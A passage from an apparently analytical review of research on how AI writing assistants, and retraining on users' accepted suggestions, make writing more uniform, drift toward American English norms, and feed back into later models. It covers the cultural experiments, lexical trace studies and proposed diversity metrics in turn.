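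The researchers also used a detection program to estimate how many texts AI had written each month. They tested whether later variance could be predicted better from past variance and earlier AI use together than from past variance alone. It could for abstracts and Reddit stories, but not for Patch.

This suggests, but can't prove, that AI made the texts more alike. One quantity can help predict another because a third factor causes both. A change in who posts, what they write about or how long their texts are could also narrow the range of styles. The sudden drop on Patch is especially hard to attribute to AI, since contributors would have needed time to adopt ChatGPT. The Reddit test is also fragile, because it uses 20 months of history for each quantity and has to estimate 41 coefficients from 62 months of data. The detection program works best on texts that AI wrote almost entirely, so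 the study provides little evidence about light editing.

Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, found a similar change in college admissions essays. They compared personal statements that 372,793 applicants wrote before or after ChatGPT's release. Vocabulary became more varied, but ideas became less diverse, both within each essay and between applicants. Controlled experiments produced the same combination, which strengthens the case that AI contributed. Raters still judged the later essays more creative, apparently because of their more varied vocabulary.

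*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) points out that most earlier research measured words or ideas and ignored structure, such as how deeply an essay develops its argument. Essays could therefore become more alike in ways that few researchers have measured.

The share of people using AI affects these trends in a less obvious way. Suppose a proportion *p* of texts are AI rewrites, with mean μ_A and variance σ²_A on some measure, and the rest are human texts with mean μ_H and variance σ²_H. The variance of all the texts together is

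$$p\,\sigma_A^2 + (1-p)\,\sigma_H^2 + p(1-p)(\mu_A-\mu_H)^2.$$

The last term reflects the gap between the two groups. Suppose people average 16 words a sentence with a variance of 40, while rewrites average 22 words with a variance of 20.

| Share of texts that AI rewrote | Variance of all texts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40.0 |
| 20% | **41.8** |
| 50% | 39.0 |
| 80% | 29.8 |
| 100% | 20.0 |

When AI has rewritten a fifth of the texts, the whole set looks slightly more diverse than before, even though the rewrites are much more alike than the texts they replaced. The loss of diversity becomes obvious only when most people use AI. A study that finds no change across a population therefore can't rule out homogenization among the people who use AI.

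This also affects how to interpret the decline since 2022. Sourati and colleagues found that average scores on their complexity measures rose while the variance fell. If AI rewriting caused both changes, the rewritten texts must have become so alike that overall variance fell despite the new gap between assisted and unassisted writing.

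## Convergence on majority-culture writing norms

When people's writing becomes more alike, some writers usually change more than others. An American who accepts American-sounding suggestions may write much as before, while a writer in India or Japan who accepts the same suggestions moves further from their usual style. Researchers have studied this with general-purpose models, none known to have learned from accepted suggestions. The results show whose norms such assistants favor, but not whether optimizing for acceptance would strengthen or weaken the effect.

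### An experiment in India and the United States

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports the most direct test. The participants were 60 lifelong residents of India and 58 of the United States. Each wrote four short texts in English, of at least 50 words each: one about a favorite food, one about a favorite public figure, one about a favorite festival or holiday, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to receive inline suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o.

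They then computed the semantic similarity of every pair of texts on the same topic. The average similarity between an Indian's text and an American's was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them, a rise of 0.44 standard deviations. Texts also became more alike within each country, by 0.26 standard deviations among Indians and 0.33 among Americans. The statistical tests treat thousands of pairs as independent, although the pairs come from only 118 people, so the results are less certain than they look.

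To find out which group moved toward the other, the researchers also compared Indians' and Americans' texts when only one group had suggestions. Suggestions brought Indians' texts 0.22 standard deviations closer to what Americans wrote unaided, and Americans' texts 0.12 standard deviations closer to what Indians wrote unaided. The Indians seem to have moved further, but both effects are small.

The researchers also trained programs to guess a writer's country from the text. A program that always guessed the larger group would have been right about 55% of the time.

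| Accuracy of guessing the country | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| All four tasks | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| Leave request only | 82.9% | **60%** |

Unlike the programs that other researchers tested on AI rewrites, the one for assisted texts was trained on assisted texts, so it could have detected any remaining differences. It found very few in the leave requests.

Corrected grammar doesn't seem to explain the convergence. The errors flagged by a grammar checker fell by similar amounts in both countries, and the fall was statistically significant only for Americans. Vocabulary did change, though. Without suggestions, Indians' texts had a lower type-token ratio than Americans', but the ratio rose with suggestions until the difference was no longer significant. As with van Nuenen's rewritten stories, individual texts became more varied while the groups became more alike.

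Texts about festivals and food also lost detail when people wrote with suggestions. One person writing about Diwali without suggestions mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi, lighting earthen lamps and honoring cows. Another, who had suggestions, mentioned lamps and fireworks but gave more space to family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth." Someone writing about biryani without suggestions said they cooked it in the Malabar style with nutmeg, while someone with suggestions praised its "rich flavors and spices." Different people wrote these texts and the researchers chose the examples, so they illustrate the loss of detail but don't measure it.

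There is much less evidence that suggestions changed which foods, festivals or people the Indian participants chose. The assistant always first suggested pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival. No Indian participants chose sushi without suggestions, and three of 36 did with them. Three of 24 chose Christmas without suggestions and five of 36 did with them, which is almost the same share.

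The share of Indians who chose an Indian public figure rose from 54% without suggestions to 64% with them, even though the assistant's first suggestions were almost all Western celebrities. The 64% comes from Agarwal and colleagues' list of choices, in which 23 of the 36 people with suggestions chose an Indian figure. They report a fall to 44%, but they seem to have counted the 16 different names on the list instead of the people who chose them.

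The experiment has other limits. India and the United States each contain many cultures, and neither represents "non-Western" or "Western" writing in general. The Indian participants worked on an international website and 85% had a degree, so they may have been more used to American English than most Indians, which would make the measured effect too small. On the other hand, people writing 50 words for a small payment have little reason to reject a passable suggestion, and they may be more careful with a real letter. A single session also can't show whether their unaided writing changes later.

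### What a designer would see

Indian participants accepted more suggestions than American participants did, even though the suggestions suited them less well. In the public figure task, no Indian participant wrote about the first person the assistant suggested.

| | Indians | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| **Acceptance rate, averaged over tasks** | 25% | 19% |
| Share of text from suggestions | 53% | 42% |
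| Tasks in which the writer changed a suggestion | 64% | 59% |
| Seconds per task without suggestions | 278 | 232 |
| Seconds per task with suggestions | 180 | 161 |
| **Reduction in time** | 35% | 30% |

A designer who looked only at the acceptance rates would conclude that the assistant suited Indians better and didn't need more Indian content. The share of text that came from suggestions would lead to the same conclusion.

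Agarwal and colleagues argue that Indians had to work harder for the same benefit, but their evidence is weak. They report that Indians changed suggestions in significantly more tasks. However, their test treats each of 200 random resamples of the data as a new observation, and a gap of four percentage points across 260 tasks could easily be chance. Indians also accepted more suggestions per task, so they had more opportunities to change one.

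According to the paper's summary, Americans gained more efficiency, but the reduction in time did not differ significantly between the groups. The claim is based on each person's writing speed divided by the number of suggestions they accepted. Suppose two people write 0.3 words a second unaided and each accepted suggestion adds 0.05. Someone who accepts two scores 0.4/2, or 0.20, and someone who accepts five scores 0.55/5, or 0.11. The second person appears to benefit less, although every suggestion helped both of them equally.

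The poor fit therefore shows up more in the content of the suggestions and the resulting texts than in time or effort. An engineer who measured both time saved and the acceptance rate would still miss it.

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026), a later experiment with 149 people, adapted the same tasks and found a similar gap in acceptance. Indians accepted 10% of suggestions and Americans 5%, and suggestions supplied 44% of Indians' text compared with 18% of Americans'. The two groups changed suggestions about equally often. Everyone had an assistant, so the experiment can't confirm that suggestions made the groups' writing more alike. Most participants had also seen a description of the AI's supposed values, which may have affected how they used it.

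The reason Indians accept more suggestions is unclear. English is a second language for most of them, and non-native speakers also accepted more suggestions in the email experiment by Buschek and colleagues. Agarwal and colleagues also cite research in which people outside the West trusted AI more than Americans did.

### Training data, raters and shared drafts

An assistant can acquire a cultural default from its training data. When preparing their experiment, Agarwal and colleagues told GPT-4o to give American suggestions. The instruction changed little, because the model already gave Western suggestions by default and switched to Indian ones when the text mentioned something Indian. The default therefore matters most at the start of a text, when there are few cultural cues.

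Writers may not be able to avoid majority-culture norms by asking a model for another variety of English. *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (Ugwuanyi, Mair and colleagues, 2026) describes trials by scholars who study varieties of English. Christian Mair found that models could not keep to British spelling for more than a few paragraphs. When he asked for Nigerian or Jamaican English, he got text full of Nigerian Pidgin or Jamaican Creole instead of the standard English that educated Nigerians and Jamaicans write. Maria Kuteeva had ChatGPT rewrite an academic abstract in Nigerian English, and the result was too exaggerated to pass as academic writing. These are only individual trials, but they suggest that a Nigerian researcher may have to choose between American English and an exaggerated version of Nigerian English.

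Preference training could reinforce the default if raters, or the reward models trained on their choices, favor mainstream English. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. They used software to convert existing questions and answers into this variety, so "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" All 17 models gave higher average scores to the mainstream versions of the answers, even when the question was in African American Language. The models were also four percentage points less accurate, on average, at identifying the better of two answers when the text had been converted.

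The models' scores may partly reflect awkward conversions. Speakers of African American Language had rated text from one of the conversion tools at only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. The researchers also used the models to score 2,365 human-written texts in African American Language, mostly tweets, and mainstream versions also written by people. Six models scored the mainstream versions higher, nine scored the African American Language texts higher, and two showed no significant difference. These texts were unusual input for a reward model because they didn't answer a question. It is plausible that preference training pushes writing toward mainstream English, but these results don't settle whether it does.

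Even an assistant with no cultural bias would make writers more alike if it gave them all the same draft. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues tested this in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026). They had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write emails in their own language, asking a supervisor for a favor, disagreeing or refusing a task. Each person wrote one email alone, one from a direct draft and one from an indirect draft. The researchers counted markers of indirectness and politeness per 100 words, such as apologies and phrases like "would it be possible to." Without a draft, Japanese writers used significantly more of these markers than Americans.

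The table gives the average change from each group's unaided emails. The last column is the Japanese change minus the American change, so a negative number means markers fell more, or rose less, in Japanese emails than in American ones.

| Draft | Japanese emails | American emails | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct draft for everyone | −3.70 | −0.53 | **−3.17** |
| Indirect draft for everyone | +0.23 | +4.90 | **−4.67** |
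| Each group's usual style | +0.23 | −0.53 | +0.76 |

Giving everyone the same draft, whether direct or indirect, narrowed the usual difference between American and Japanese emails. The direct draft mostly changed the Japanese emails, and the indirect draft mostly changed the American ones. Giving each country the draft that matched its usual style slightly widened the difference.

Sakai and colleagues conclude that drafts have more influence when they clash with the writer's culture. A simpler explanation is that words from the draft made up 87% to 95% of the finished emails on average, so people's emails changed most when the draft was furthest from their usual style. Japanese writers resisted the direct draft a little, keeping slightly less of it than of the indirect one.

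The researchers chose drafts that differed as much as possible, so everyday drafts would probably have smaller effects. A Japanese user might also get a more suitable draft in practice, because the models the researchers tried already adapt somewhat to the language of the prompt. They used 10.5 markers per 100 words when prompted in Japanese and 7.8 in English. Adapting to the language can't help when an Indian and an American both write in English.

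As in the other two experiments, the people further from American norms used the assistant more. Of the Japanese participants, 97% asked for a draft both times it was available, compared with 64% of Americans. The analysis excluded participants who didn't ask both times, so its results describe people who use drafts, not everyone with access to them.

### The majority of users and the dominant culture

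Most of an assistant's users may belong to a different culture from the one that dominates its training data. Because acceptance logs record those users' choices, optimizing for acceptance could pull the assistant away from American norms.

Suppose 70% of an assistant's users are in India and 30% are in the United States. When they start writing about a favorite festival, they accept a suggestion typical of their own country 40% of the time and one typical of the other country 5% of the time.

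| First suggestion for everyone | Indians accept | Americans accept | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christmas | 5% | 40% | 15.5% |
| Diwali | 40% | 5% | **29.5%** |

An assistant tuned for acceptances would learn to suggest Diwali. This would correct the training data's bias for most users but give a worse suggestion to Americans and to the many Indians who celebrate something else. As in the earlier example with brisk, warm and formal writers, the assistant learns the majority's style unless it can tell people apart.

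The correction might never happen, though, if the assistant has only suggested Christmas, because its log would contain no responses to Diwali. People may also accept text from another culture because it seems polished or saves time. If Indians accepted an American-style leave request as often as an Indian-style one, the assistant could not learn from their acceptances to prefer the Indian style. Agarwal and colleagues did not test an assistant with Indian defaults, so their experiment can't show whether the correction would happen.

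### Wanting to sound standard

Many people who write in a second language want an assistant to make their English more standard. If they accept its suggestions for that reason, they partly want the convergence.

Academic English was becoming more uniform before chatbots existed. For *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) trained programs to guess authors' native language from the abstracts of computer science papers. The study covered eight groups: American English, British English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The better program was right 72.8% of the time for papers published up to 2015, 65.0% for 2016 to 2022, and 63.3% for 2023 to 2025. Only the first drop was statistically significant, and it coincided with the spread of better machine translation.

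The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that researchers were already using tools to sound more standard. The topics of papers changed over the same period, and the study inferred authors' native languages from their names and workplaces. The decline was also uneven. Japanese authors became much harder to identify, while Chinese authors were about as easy to identify in the latest papers as in the earliest.

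Utami and Sasano then had GPT-4o rewrite the abstracts. The program had recognized 56% of the British abstracts from 2015 or earlier, but only 11% after GPT-4o rewrote them. Native speakers can therefore lose the traces of their own variety of English too.

The researchers see this as a move toward American English, which fits the older abstracts better than the recent ones. Their accuracy figures imply that rewriting roughly doubled the number of older abstracts that the program labeled American, from about 58 to 114 out of 400. Among the abstracts from 2023 to 2025, American labels rose only from about 85 to 97, while Korean labels rose from about 106 to 168. This is probably because GPT-4o's style has features that the program had learned to associate with Korean authors, rather than because GPT-4o made the abstracts sound Korean.

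Other changes in the original abstracts also point to a common style that isn't simply American. Chinese and Korean authors came to use about as many subordinate clauses as Europeans, and European authors came to use fewer articles such as "the", moving toward the levels once typical of East Asian authors.

In other kinds of writing, politeness seems especially likely to disappear. For *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026) collected emails, social media posts and news articles in Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English and asked five small open models to make them more professional and grammatically correct. The rewrites lost 72% of the politeness markers and other social cues, 56% of the distinctive grammar and 37% of the distinctive vocabulary. "Respected sir" became "Hello," and "do the needful" became "take necessary action."

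The paper also gives a much lower average loss of about 10%, but that figure seems to include texts that had no such features to lose. The researchers did not test commercial models or ask readers what they thought of the changes. The count of lost features also includes any changes the writer would have welcomed, such as "discuss about" becoming "discuss" in an application to a British university.

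### Access and loss

There is a good case for helping people write in mainstream English. In the discussion by Ugwuanyi and colleagues, Iker Erdocia notes that academic English can be hard for people who speak other varieties, and that AI can help early-career and multilingual researchers with little other support. He is agnostic about whether this makes publishing more democratic, because AI also raises serious concerns about authorship, originality and academic integrity. Still, researchers who can't afford an editor may benefit a great deal from free AI help. Mire and colleagues cite research showing that many listeners treat African American Language as inferior, which puts its speakers at a disadvantage in schools and workplaces. A writer whose readers share this prejudice can have sound reasons for accepting mainstream wording.

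The measured benefits are mostly in speed. Indian participants finished their texts 35% sooner with suggestions. But none of these experiments had employers, editors or teachers judge the texts, so they can't show how much a writer gains by sounding standard.

Writers who sound standard may also now be suspected of using AI. Esther Airemionkhale, a doctoral researcher in the same discussion, avoids words such as "delve" because reviewers might think that AI wrote her paper. She also worries that AI would weaken her voice.

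The argument for access applies much better to grammar than to content. A writer who wants help with articles and verb forms does not need to drop the Malabar recipe from a description of biryani. Inline suggestions and full drafts tend to change both grammar and content, because they supply new phrases instead of correcting the writer's own.

What counts as standard also depends on the reader. "Kindly do the needful" may look odd to an American client but polite to a colleague in Delhi. Sakai and colleagues suggest that Japanese writers edited the direct draft more because an email with too few courtesies can offend a superior in Japan. American wording could hurt these writers even if they wanted to sound professional.

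Choices that benefit individual writers can also add up to a collective loss, as Doshi and Hauser found with stories. If readers penalize Nigerian English, each Nigerian author may do better by accepting American wording. But if most of them accept it, readers will see less Nigerian English in published work and may become even less tolerant of it. No study here followed readers long enough to test this.

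## When assisted writing feeds the next model

A model that suggests text can influence what later models learn through two loops. In the fast loop, a system learns from users' reactions to its own suggestions. Cursor's coding assistant, for example, retrains this way in about two hours. The data covers only the suggestions users saw, not how they would have responded to other text. In the slow loop, people publish writing that an assistant helped with, and developers later collect it to train new models. This takes months or years, but it can spread one model's writing patterns to other companies' models.

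Researchers have observed some steps in these loops and only modelled others.

| Loop | Step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Developers retrain a system on reactions to its suggestions | Observed in code completion |
| Fast | The system's suggestions become less varied as a result | Modelled, as in the example below |
| Slow | People publish text with wording that models favor | Observed |
| Slow | People start to use that wording without help | Observed in speech and small experiments |
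| Slow | New models learn from such text and become less varied | Observed in laboratory training, inferred for commercial models |

### How a small lead can grow

To illustrate the fast loop with invented numbers, suppose people end their emails with either "Best wishes" or "Take care," and 60% of the emails in a system's training data use "Best wishes." The system suggests each phrase in proportion to the square of its share, which favors the more common one. As in the earlier example of two thank-you openings, a 60% share of the training data becomes 69% of the suggestions. Every writer accepts the suggested phrase, and the system retrains on the resulting emails.

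If a share *u* of emails come from people writing without the assistant, and 60% of those people still choose "Best wishes," its share *x* changes in each round to

$$x_{\text{next}} = (1-u)\,\frac{x^2}{x^2+(1-x)^2} + 0.6u.$$

The table shows the share of emails that end with "Best wishes."

| Round of training | Everyone accepts the suggestion | A fifth of suggestions are random | Half of emails are unassisted |
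|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 69% | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | 84% | 72% | 68% |
| 3 | 96% | 80% | 71% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 85% | 73% |
| Eventually | **100%** | **89%** | **75%** |

In the first case, "Take care" almost disappears after four rounds, although writers accept it every time they see it. Engineers can prevent this through exploration, which means sometimes showing options at random to learn how people respond. Here a fifth of suggestions are random, with equal odds for each phrase, and the drift stops at 89%. Exploration also lets engineers compare the phrases fairly. If writers accept both at the same rate, "Best wishes" leads because the system shows it more often.

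Unassisted writing halts the drift earlier, at 75%, because it keeps adding people's own preferences to the training data. This works only if the system learns from all emails. If it learned only from accepted suggestions, people who ignored suggestions would have no influence on the next version.

The drift also depends on the system favoring the leading phrase. A system that showed each phrase in proportion to its share would stay near 60/40, apart from random variation. If a system showed only its top candidate, as Smart Compose does, and everyone accepted it, the leading phrase would reach 100% in a single round.

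### Traces in research papers and news

The slow loop, in which assisted writing becomes training data for the next model, starts with published text. Researchers search that text for words that chatbots use unusually often, such as "delve" and "underscore." These words come from general-purpose chatbots, so their spread doesn't show what training on accepted suggestions would add.

Biomedical research has the longest series of estimates. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, estimated that AI had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, refined the method and applied it to the full text of 1.2 million papers. They fitted a straight line to each word's frequency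 from 2018 to 2022 and extended it to estimate how often people would have used the word without AI.

For December 2025, the line predicted that 33% of abstracts would contain the word "these," but 50% did. If a share *p* would contain the word anyway and a share *q* actually does, the share of abstracts that AI helped with is at least

$$\frac{q-p}{1-p} = \frac{0.50-0.33}{1-0.33} \approx 0.25.$$

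This is a minimum because the formula assumes that every AI-assisted abstract contains "these." Looking for any word from a large set brings the minimum closer to the true share, since nearly every assisted text should contain at least one. The researchers used such sets to estimate that AI had helped with 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers that month. A paper counts even if AI edited only one section.

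Before 2023, authors in countries where most people are not native English speakers used these words much less than authors in English-speaking countries. By 2025 the two groups used them about equally often.

The extended line becomes less reliable every year because people may copy AI wording or deliberately avoid it in their own writing. Holzwarth and colleagues think these changes are smaller and slower than the effects of direct AI editing, but their method can't separate the two.

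Such words also became more likely to appear together. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) reports correlations between them of 0.23 to 0.45 in 2024, up from 0.004 to 0.063 in 2022. This fits a single tool adding several of them to the same paper. If each had spread as a separate fashion, they would tend to turn up in different papers.

*An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (Lee, 2026) covers 398,296 Korean abstracts from 2018 to August 2026. A verb meaning "suggest" appeared in 21.4% of the 2026 abstracts, compared with an expected 5.3%, while a plain verb meaning "look into" fell to about a quarter of its expected frequency. Lee used more checks than most studies do. When applying the same method to years before ChatGPT, Lee found a false excess of at most 2.2 percentage points for single words.

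Most of the articles also had an English abstract. AI-favored words became unusually common in the English abstracts in 2023, but not in the Korean ones until late 2024. The Korean change also appeared, though less often, in articles whose English abstract showed no sign of AI, so it wasn't just a side effect of translation. Changes in subject matter explain part of the rise. Lee's estimate of the minimum share of AI-processed abstracts in 2026 falls from 33% to 14.7% when it uses only words that three language models all classified as stylistic.

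News writing has changed less. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, first identified the words that a chatbot overuses in each language. He gave GPT-4.1-mini the first halves of news sentences from 2020 and 2021 and compared its endings with the originals. In English, "emphasize" appeared near the start of 5,180 of the model's 100,000 endings and 16 of the journalists'. Verbs with that meaning were among the overused words in 24 of the 34 languages.

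Juzek then tracked how often the 20 words the model overused most in each language appeared in real news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, their frequency rose by an average of 15.1%, while the frequency of words that the model and journalists used at equal rates fell by 4.5%. The overused words became more common in 26 languages, including English (up 25.5%) and German (up 70.8%), and less common in eight, including Korean (down 22.2%).

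The comparison words make a general change in news vocabulary a less likely explanation, but the mix of news sites changed from year to year, and Juzek had no data to correct for that. The Korean result doesn't necessarily conflict with Lee's, because the Korean abstracts had barely begun to change when the news data ended. Juzek also cautions that the same kinds of words can become more common in many languages without the languages becoming more alike overall.

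### A conference whose vocabulary became more varied

Some published writing seems to contradict the idea that AI makes texts uniform. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) analyzed 14,262 papers published from 1982 to 2026 at CHI, the largest conference on how people use computers. Vocabulary variety, adjusted for length, rose by 18.9% between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026, and sentence lengths within papers varied as much as before. The researchers conclude that the prose did not homogenize.

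But both measures describe variety within a paper. That variety can rise while papers become more alike, as happened with the two thank-you notes. The study's most direct measure of similarity between papers is the share of four-word phrases that occur in at least two of 25 randomly chosen papers. It averaged 0.39% from 2009 to 2020, rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% from 2021 to 2025, and returned to 0.39% in 2026.

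That rise is weak evidence that AI made the papers more alike, because it is small and began three conferences before authors could have used ChatGPT on their submissions. The fall in 2026 is weak evidence against that conclusion, because exact four-word matches miss similarities of structure, tone and meaning. Sourati and colleagues measured differences between texts and found that research abstracts had become more uniform.

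Kosch and colleagues found an unusually large change in style. They trained a program to distinguish papers from before and after 2024 using only grammatical words such as "of" and "across," which carry little information about a paper's topic. Given one paper from each period, it identified the later one 86% of the time. When they split an earlier period at 2014 instead, the figure was only 58%.

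AI is not the only possible cause. Words had started to get longer by 2021, when the conference abolished its page limit. The conference also grew quickly, and new authors may write differently from established ones. The researchers describe AI as speeding up an existing trend.

"Delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026, while "underscore" kept rising, from 0.12 to 0.83 to 1.23 over the same years. The researchers think newer models stopped overusing "delve" after it became known as a sign of AI. If so, a drop in the use of such a well-known word doesn't mean that people are using AI less.

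### Whether people keep assisted habits

Unassisted writing limits the drift only if people's own habits stay the same. Unscripted speech is better evidence of whether those habits are changing than written text, because a chatbot may have supplied the written words.

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, compared 22.1 million words of conversation from the same science and technology podcasts before and after 2022. As a group, 20 words that AI overuses became moderately more common, while their synonyms showed no significant change. The change varied by word, with "surpass" more than doubling in frequency and "crucial" falling by a quarter. The comparison with synonyms shows that speakers were not simply talking more about the things these words describe, but it can't show how speech would have changed without ChatGPT.

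Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, estimated how often speakers would have used the words ChatGPT favors if it had not been released. Their data, since extended to April 2026, cover 737,083 hours of podcasts that a program had classified as unscripted. The researchers based the estimate for each word on a synthetic control, which is a combination of other words whose frequency had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release.

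In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common than predicted 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. It later became 15% less common than predicted. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favored most, 28 rose relative to their predicted frequencies. Repeating the analysis with various earlier, hypothetical release dates showed no comparable rise, which is strong evidence that the timing was not a coincidence.

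They then tested the influence directly in an experiment with 496 people. Each played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot secretly instructed to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup." After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's word choice.

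A habit that lasts three minutes may still fade within a month. The longest test, reported in *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), had 61 students do creative tasks for a week, with 31 of them using ChatGPT on the middle five days. The table shows the average semantic similarity between students' lists of unusual uses for everyday objects.

| | Never used ChatGPT | Used ChatGPT on days 2–6 |
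|---|---|---|
| Day 1, everyone unaided | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Day 4, second group with ChatGPT | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Day 7, everyone unaided | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Day 30, everyone unaided | 0.33 | **0.39** |

A month later, the former users' ideas were still more alike than the other students', but no more creative. The gap was wider on day 30 than on day 7, which is odd because a habit should fade without practice. The object changed from day to day, and with so few students, chance may have contributed. Short lists of ideas are also very different from prose. De Rooij and Biskjaer's combined analysis likewise found only tentative signs of lasting similarity.

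*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) found that people who had practiced without AI help later produced more original ideas, on average, than people who had practiced with it and then lost it. This also suggests that the effects of assistance can outlast its use, although originality is not the same as diversity across a group.

None of this shows that people's unaided language has become less varied overall. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) argues that a claim of homogenization requires evidence that the alternatives are becoming less common. In the podcasts, words that ChatGPT avoids did not become correspondingly rarer, so speakers may have added "delve" to their vocabulary without giving up "explore."

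### Training on text from earlier models

The last step of the slow loop is easiest to study by having each model learn from the output of the one before. The result can be model collapse, in which successive models lose the variety of the original data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that rare wording goes first. Suppose a phrase occurs in one text in 1,000, and a model generates 1,000 texts to train its successor. The chance that none of them contains the phrase is

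$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

If a rare phrase doesn't appear in the text used to train a successor model, the successor has no examples of it to learn from, and a model trained only on the successor's output is unlikely to recover it. Common phrases are very unlikely to be lost this way.

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) cites experiments by Guo and colleagues in which training on model-written text reduced diversity of vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning over successive generations. According to theoretical work surveyed in *SynthSentry* (2026), how developers choose the training text helps determine what survives. If they chose text that people had accepted, and people accept familiar wording more often, rare phrases would disappear even faster.

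The usual reply is that developers don't have to train on model output alone. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* also cites two groups of researchers, led by Gerstgrasser and Kazdan, who found that keeping enough human text in the training data prevents or weakens collapse. *ForTIFAI* (2025) reports that changing training to ignore words a model already predicts with high confidence let it tolerate over 2.3 times as much model-written text before collapse began.

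This reply is a convincing answer to the most extreme experiments. Assisted writing is also a milder case than pure model output, because people choose the subject, reject some suggestions and edit others. The laboratory results therefore can't be used to estimate how much assisted writing has narrowed any commercial model.

How much human text remains depends on the source. The detection program described earlier flagged only a tenth of web pages, so a broad collection of web text would still contain plenty of human writing. A collection of recent biomedical papers would contain very few written without any help from AI.

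Yakura and colleagues report that people now pick up wording from models, so even unassisted text is no longer independent of them. Text from before ChatGPT's release avoids this problem, but it becomes more dated every year. In the email-endings example, unassisted writers kept choosing "Best wishes" 60% of the time, and the drift stopped at 75%. If reading so many assisted emails raised their preference to 70%, the drift would stop at about 83%.

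## Metrics and designs that preserve differences between writers

Developers can try to keep writers' texts distinct by changing what they measure, how they train the model, how the program presents suggestions, or which parts of the work they leave to people. Most of the evidence on these remedies comes from general-purpose models. One group of researchers trained a small model on simulated acceptances, but nobody appears to have tested any remedy on a prose assistant trained on real writers' acceptances.

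### What each metric can detect

Retention, which GitHub added to its goals for Copilot, shows when people accept suggestions but soon delete them. Measuring later edits also captures the work of repairing a suggestion. *MindCopilot* proposes an editing measure that gives more weight to changes that take more thought. For example, correcting a temperature from 273 K to 298 K takes a few keystrokes, but the writer has to notice the error and find the right figure. In logs of people revising AI suggestions, this measure correlated with editing time at 0.69, compared with 0.59 for a count of changed characters.

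Developers can also ask users how satisfied they are after they learn the outcome. *RLHS* (2025) reports an experiment unrelated to writing in which users' ratings of a model trained on immediate feedback fell significantly once they learned the outcome. Ratings of a model trained on feedback that accounted for simulated outcomes did not fall detectably, although they started marginally lower than the first model's. A writing assistant could ask a job applicant a month later whether the cover letter had led to an interview, which might expose flattery about a weak letter.

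Retention, editing and delayed satisfaction would not detect whether people are writing the same thing. Suppose ten people accept the same closing sentence for a letter, never edit it and are still happy with it a month later. All three measures would look perfect. Only a comparison with similar people who write without suggestions would show the loss. If ten of them end their letters in seven different ways, the assistant has reduced seven endings to one.

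Randomly assigning people to write with or without suggestions makes the two groups alike on average in skill, habits and opinions. If their texts then differ in variety, the cause is either the suggestions or chance. The control group shows what the assisted group would have written without suggestions, but not what any one person would have written. It also becomes less independent over time, since its members read other people's assisted emails. This method takes more work than counting acceptances because someone has to compare the texts, and users may not want a company to do that.

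A writer's older, unassisted texts can serve as a substitute. Malik and Awan measure lost identity by how much worse a program gets at recognizing writers after an assistant rewrites their text, which gives a result for each writer rather than for a population. They caution that the score depends on the recognition program, the texts and the rewriting request as well as the assistant, so a company could not quote it as a fixed property of its product.

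### An experiment on acceptance and similarity

Padmakumar and He measured acceptance and similarity in the same experiment and included essays written without help, but their two models differed in more than one kind of training. For a better test, engineers could take two copies of one model and train one further on ordinary human text and the other on suggestions that a separate group of users had accepted or rejected. They would then randomly assign new writers to use one of the copies or write without suggestions, and give everyone the same tasks.

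For each group of *n* writers, the researchers would record the acceptance rate and the average similarity of every pair of texts on the same task:

$$\bar S = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\text{similarity}(x_i,x_j).$$

The results might look like these invented figures.

| Group | Acceptance rate | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | – | 0.50 |
| Copy trained on ordinary text | 24% | 0.52 |
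| Copy trained on acceptances | **30%** | **0.56** |

Here an ordinary assistant raises similarity by 0.02, and training on acceptances adds another 0.04.

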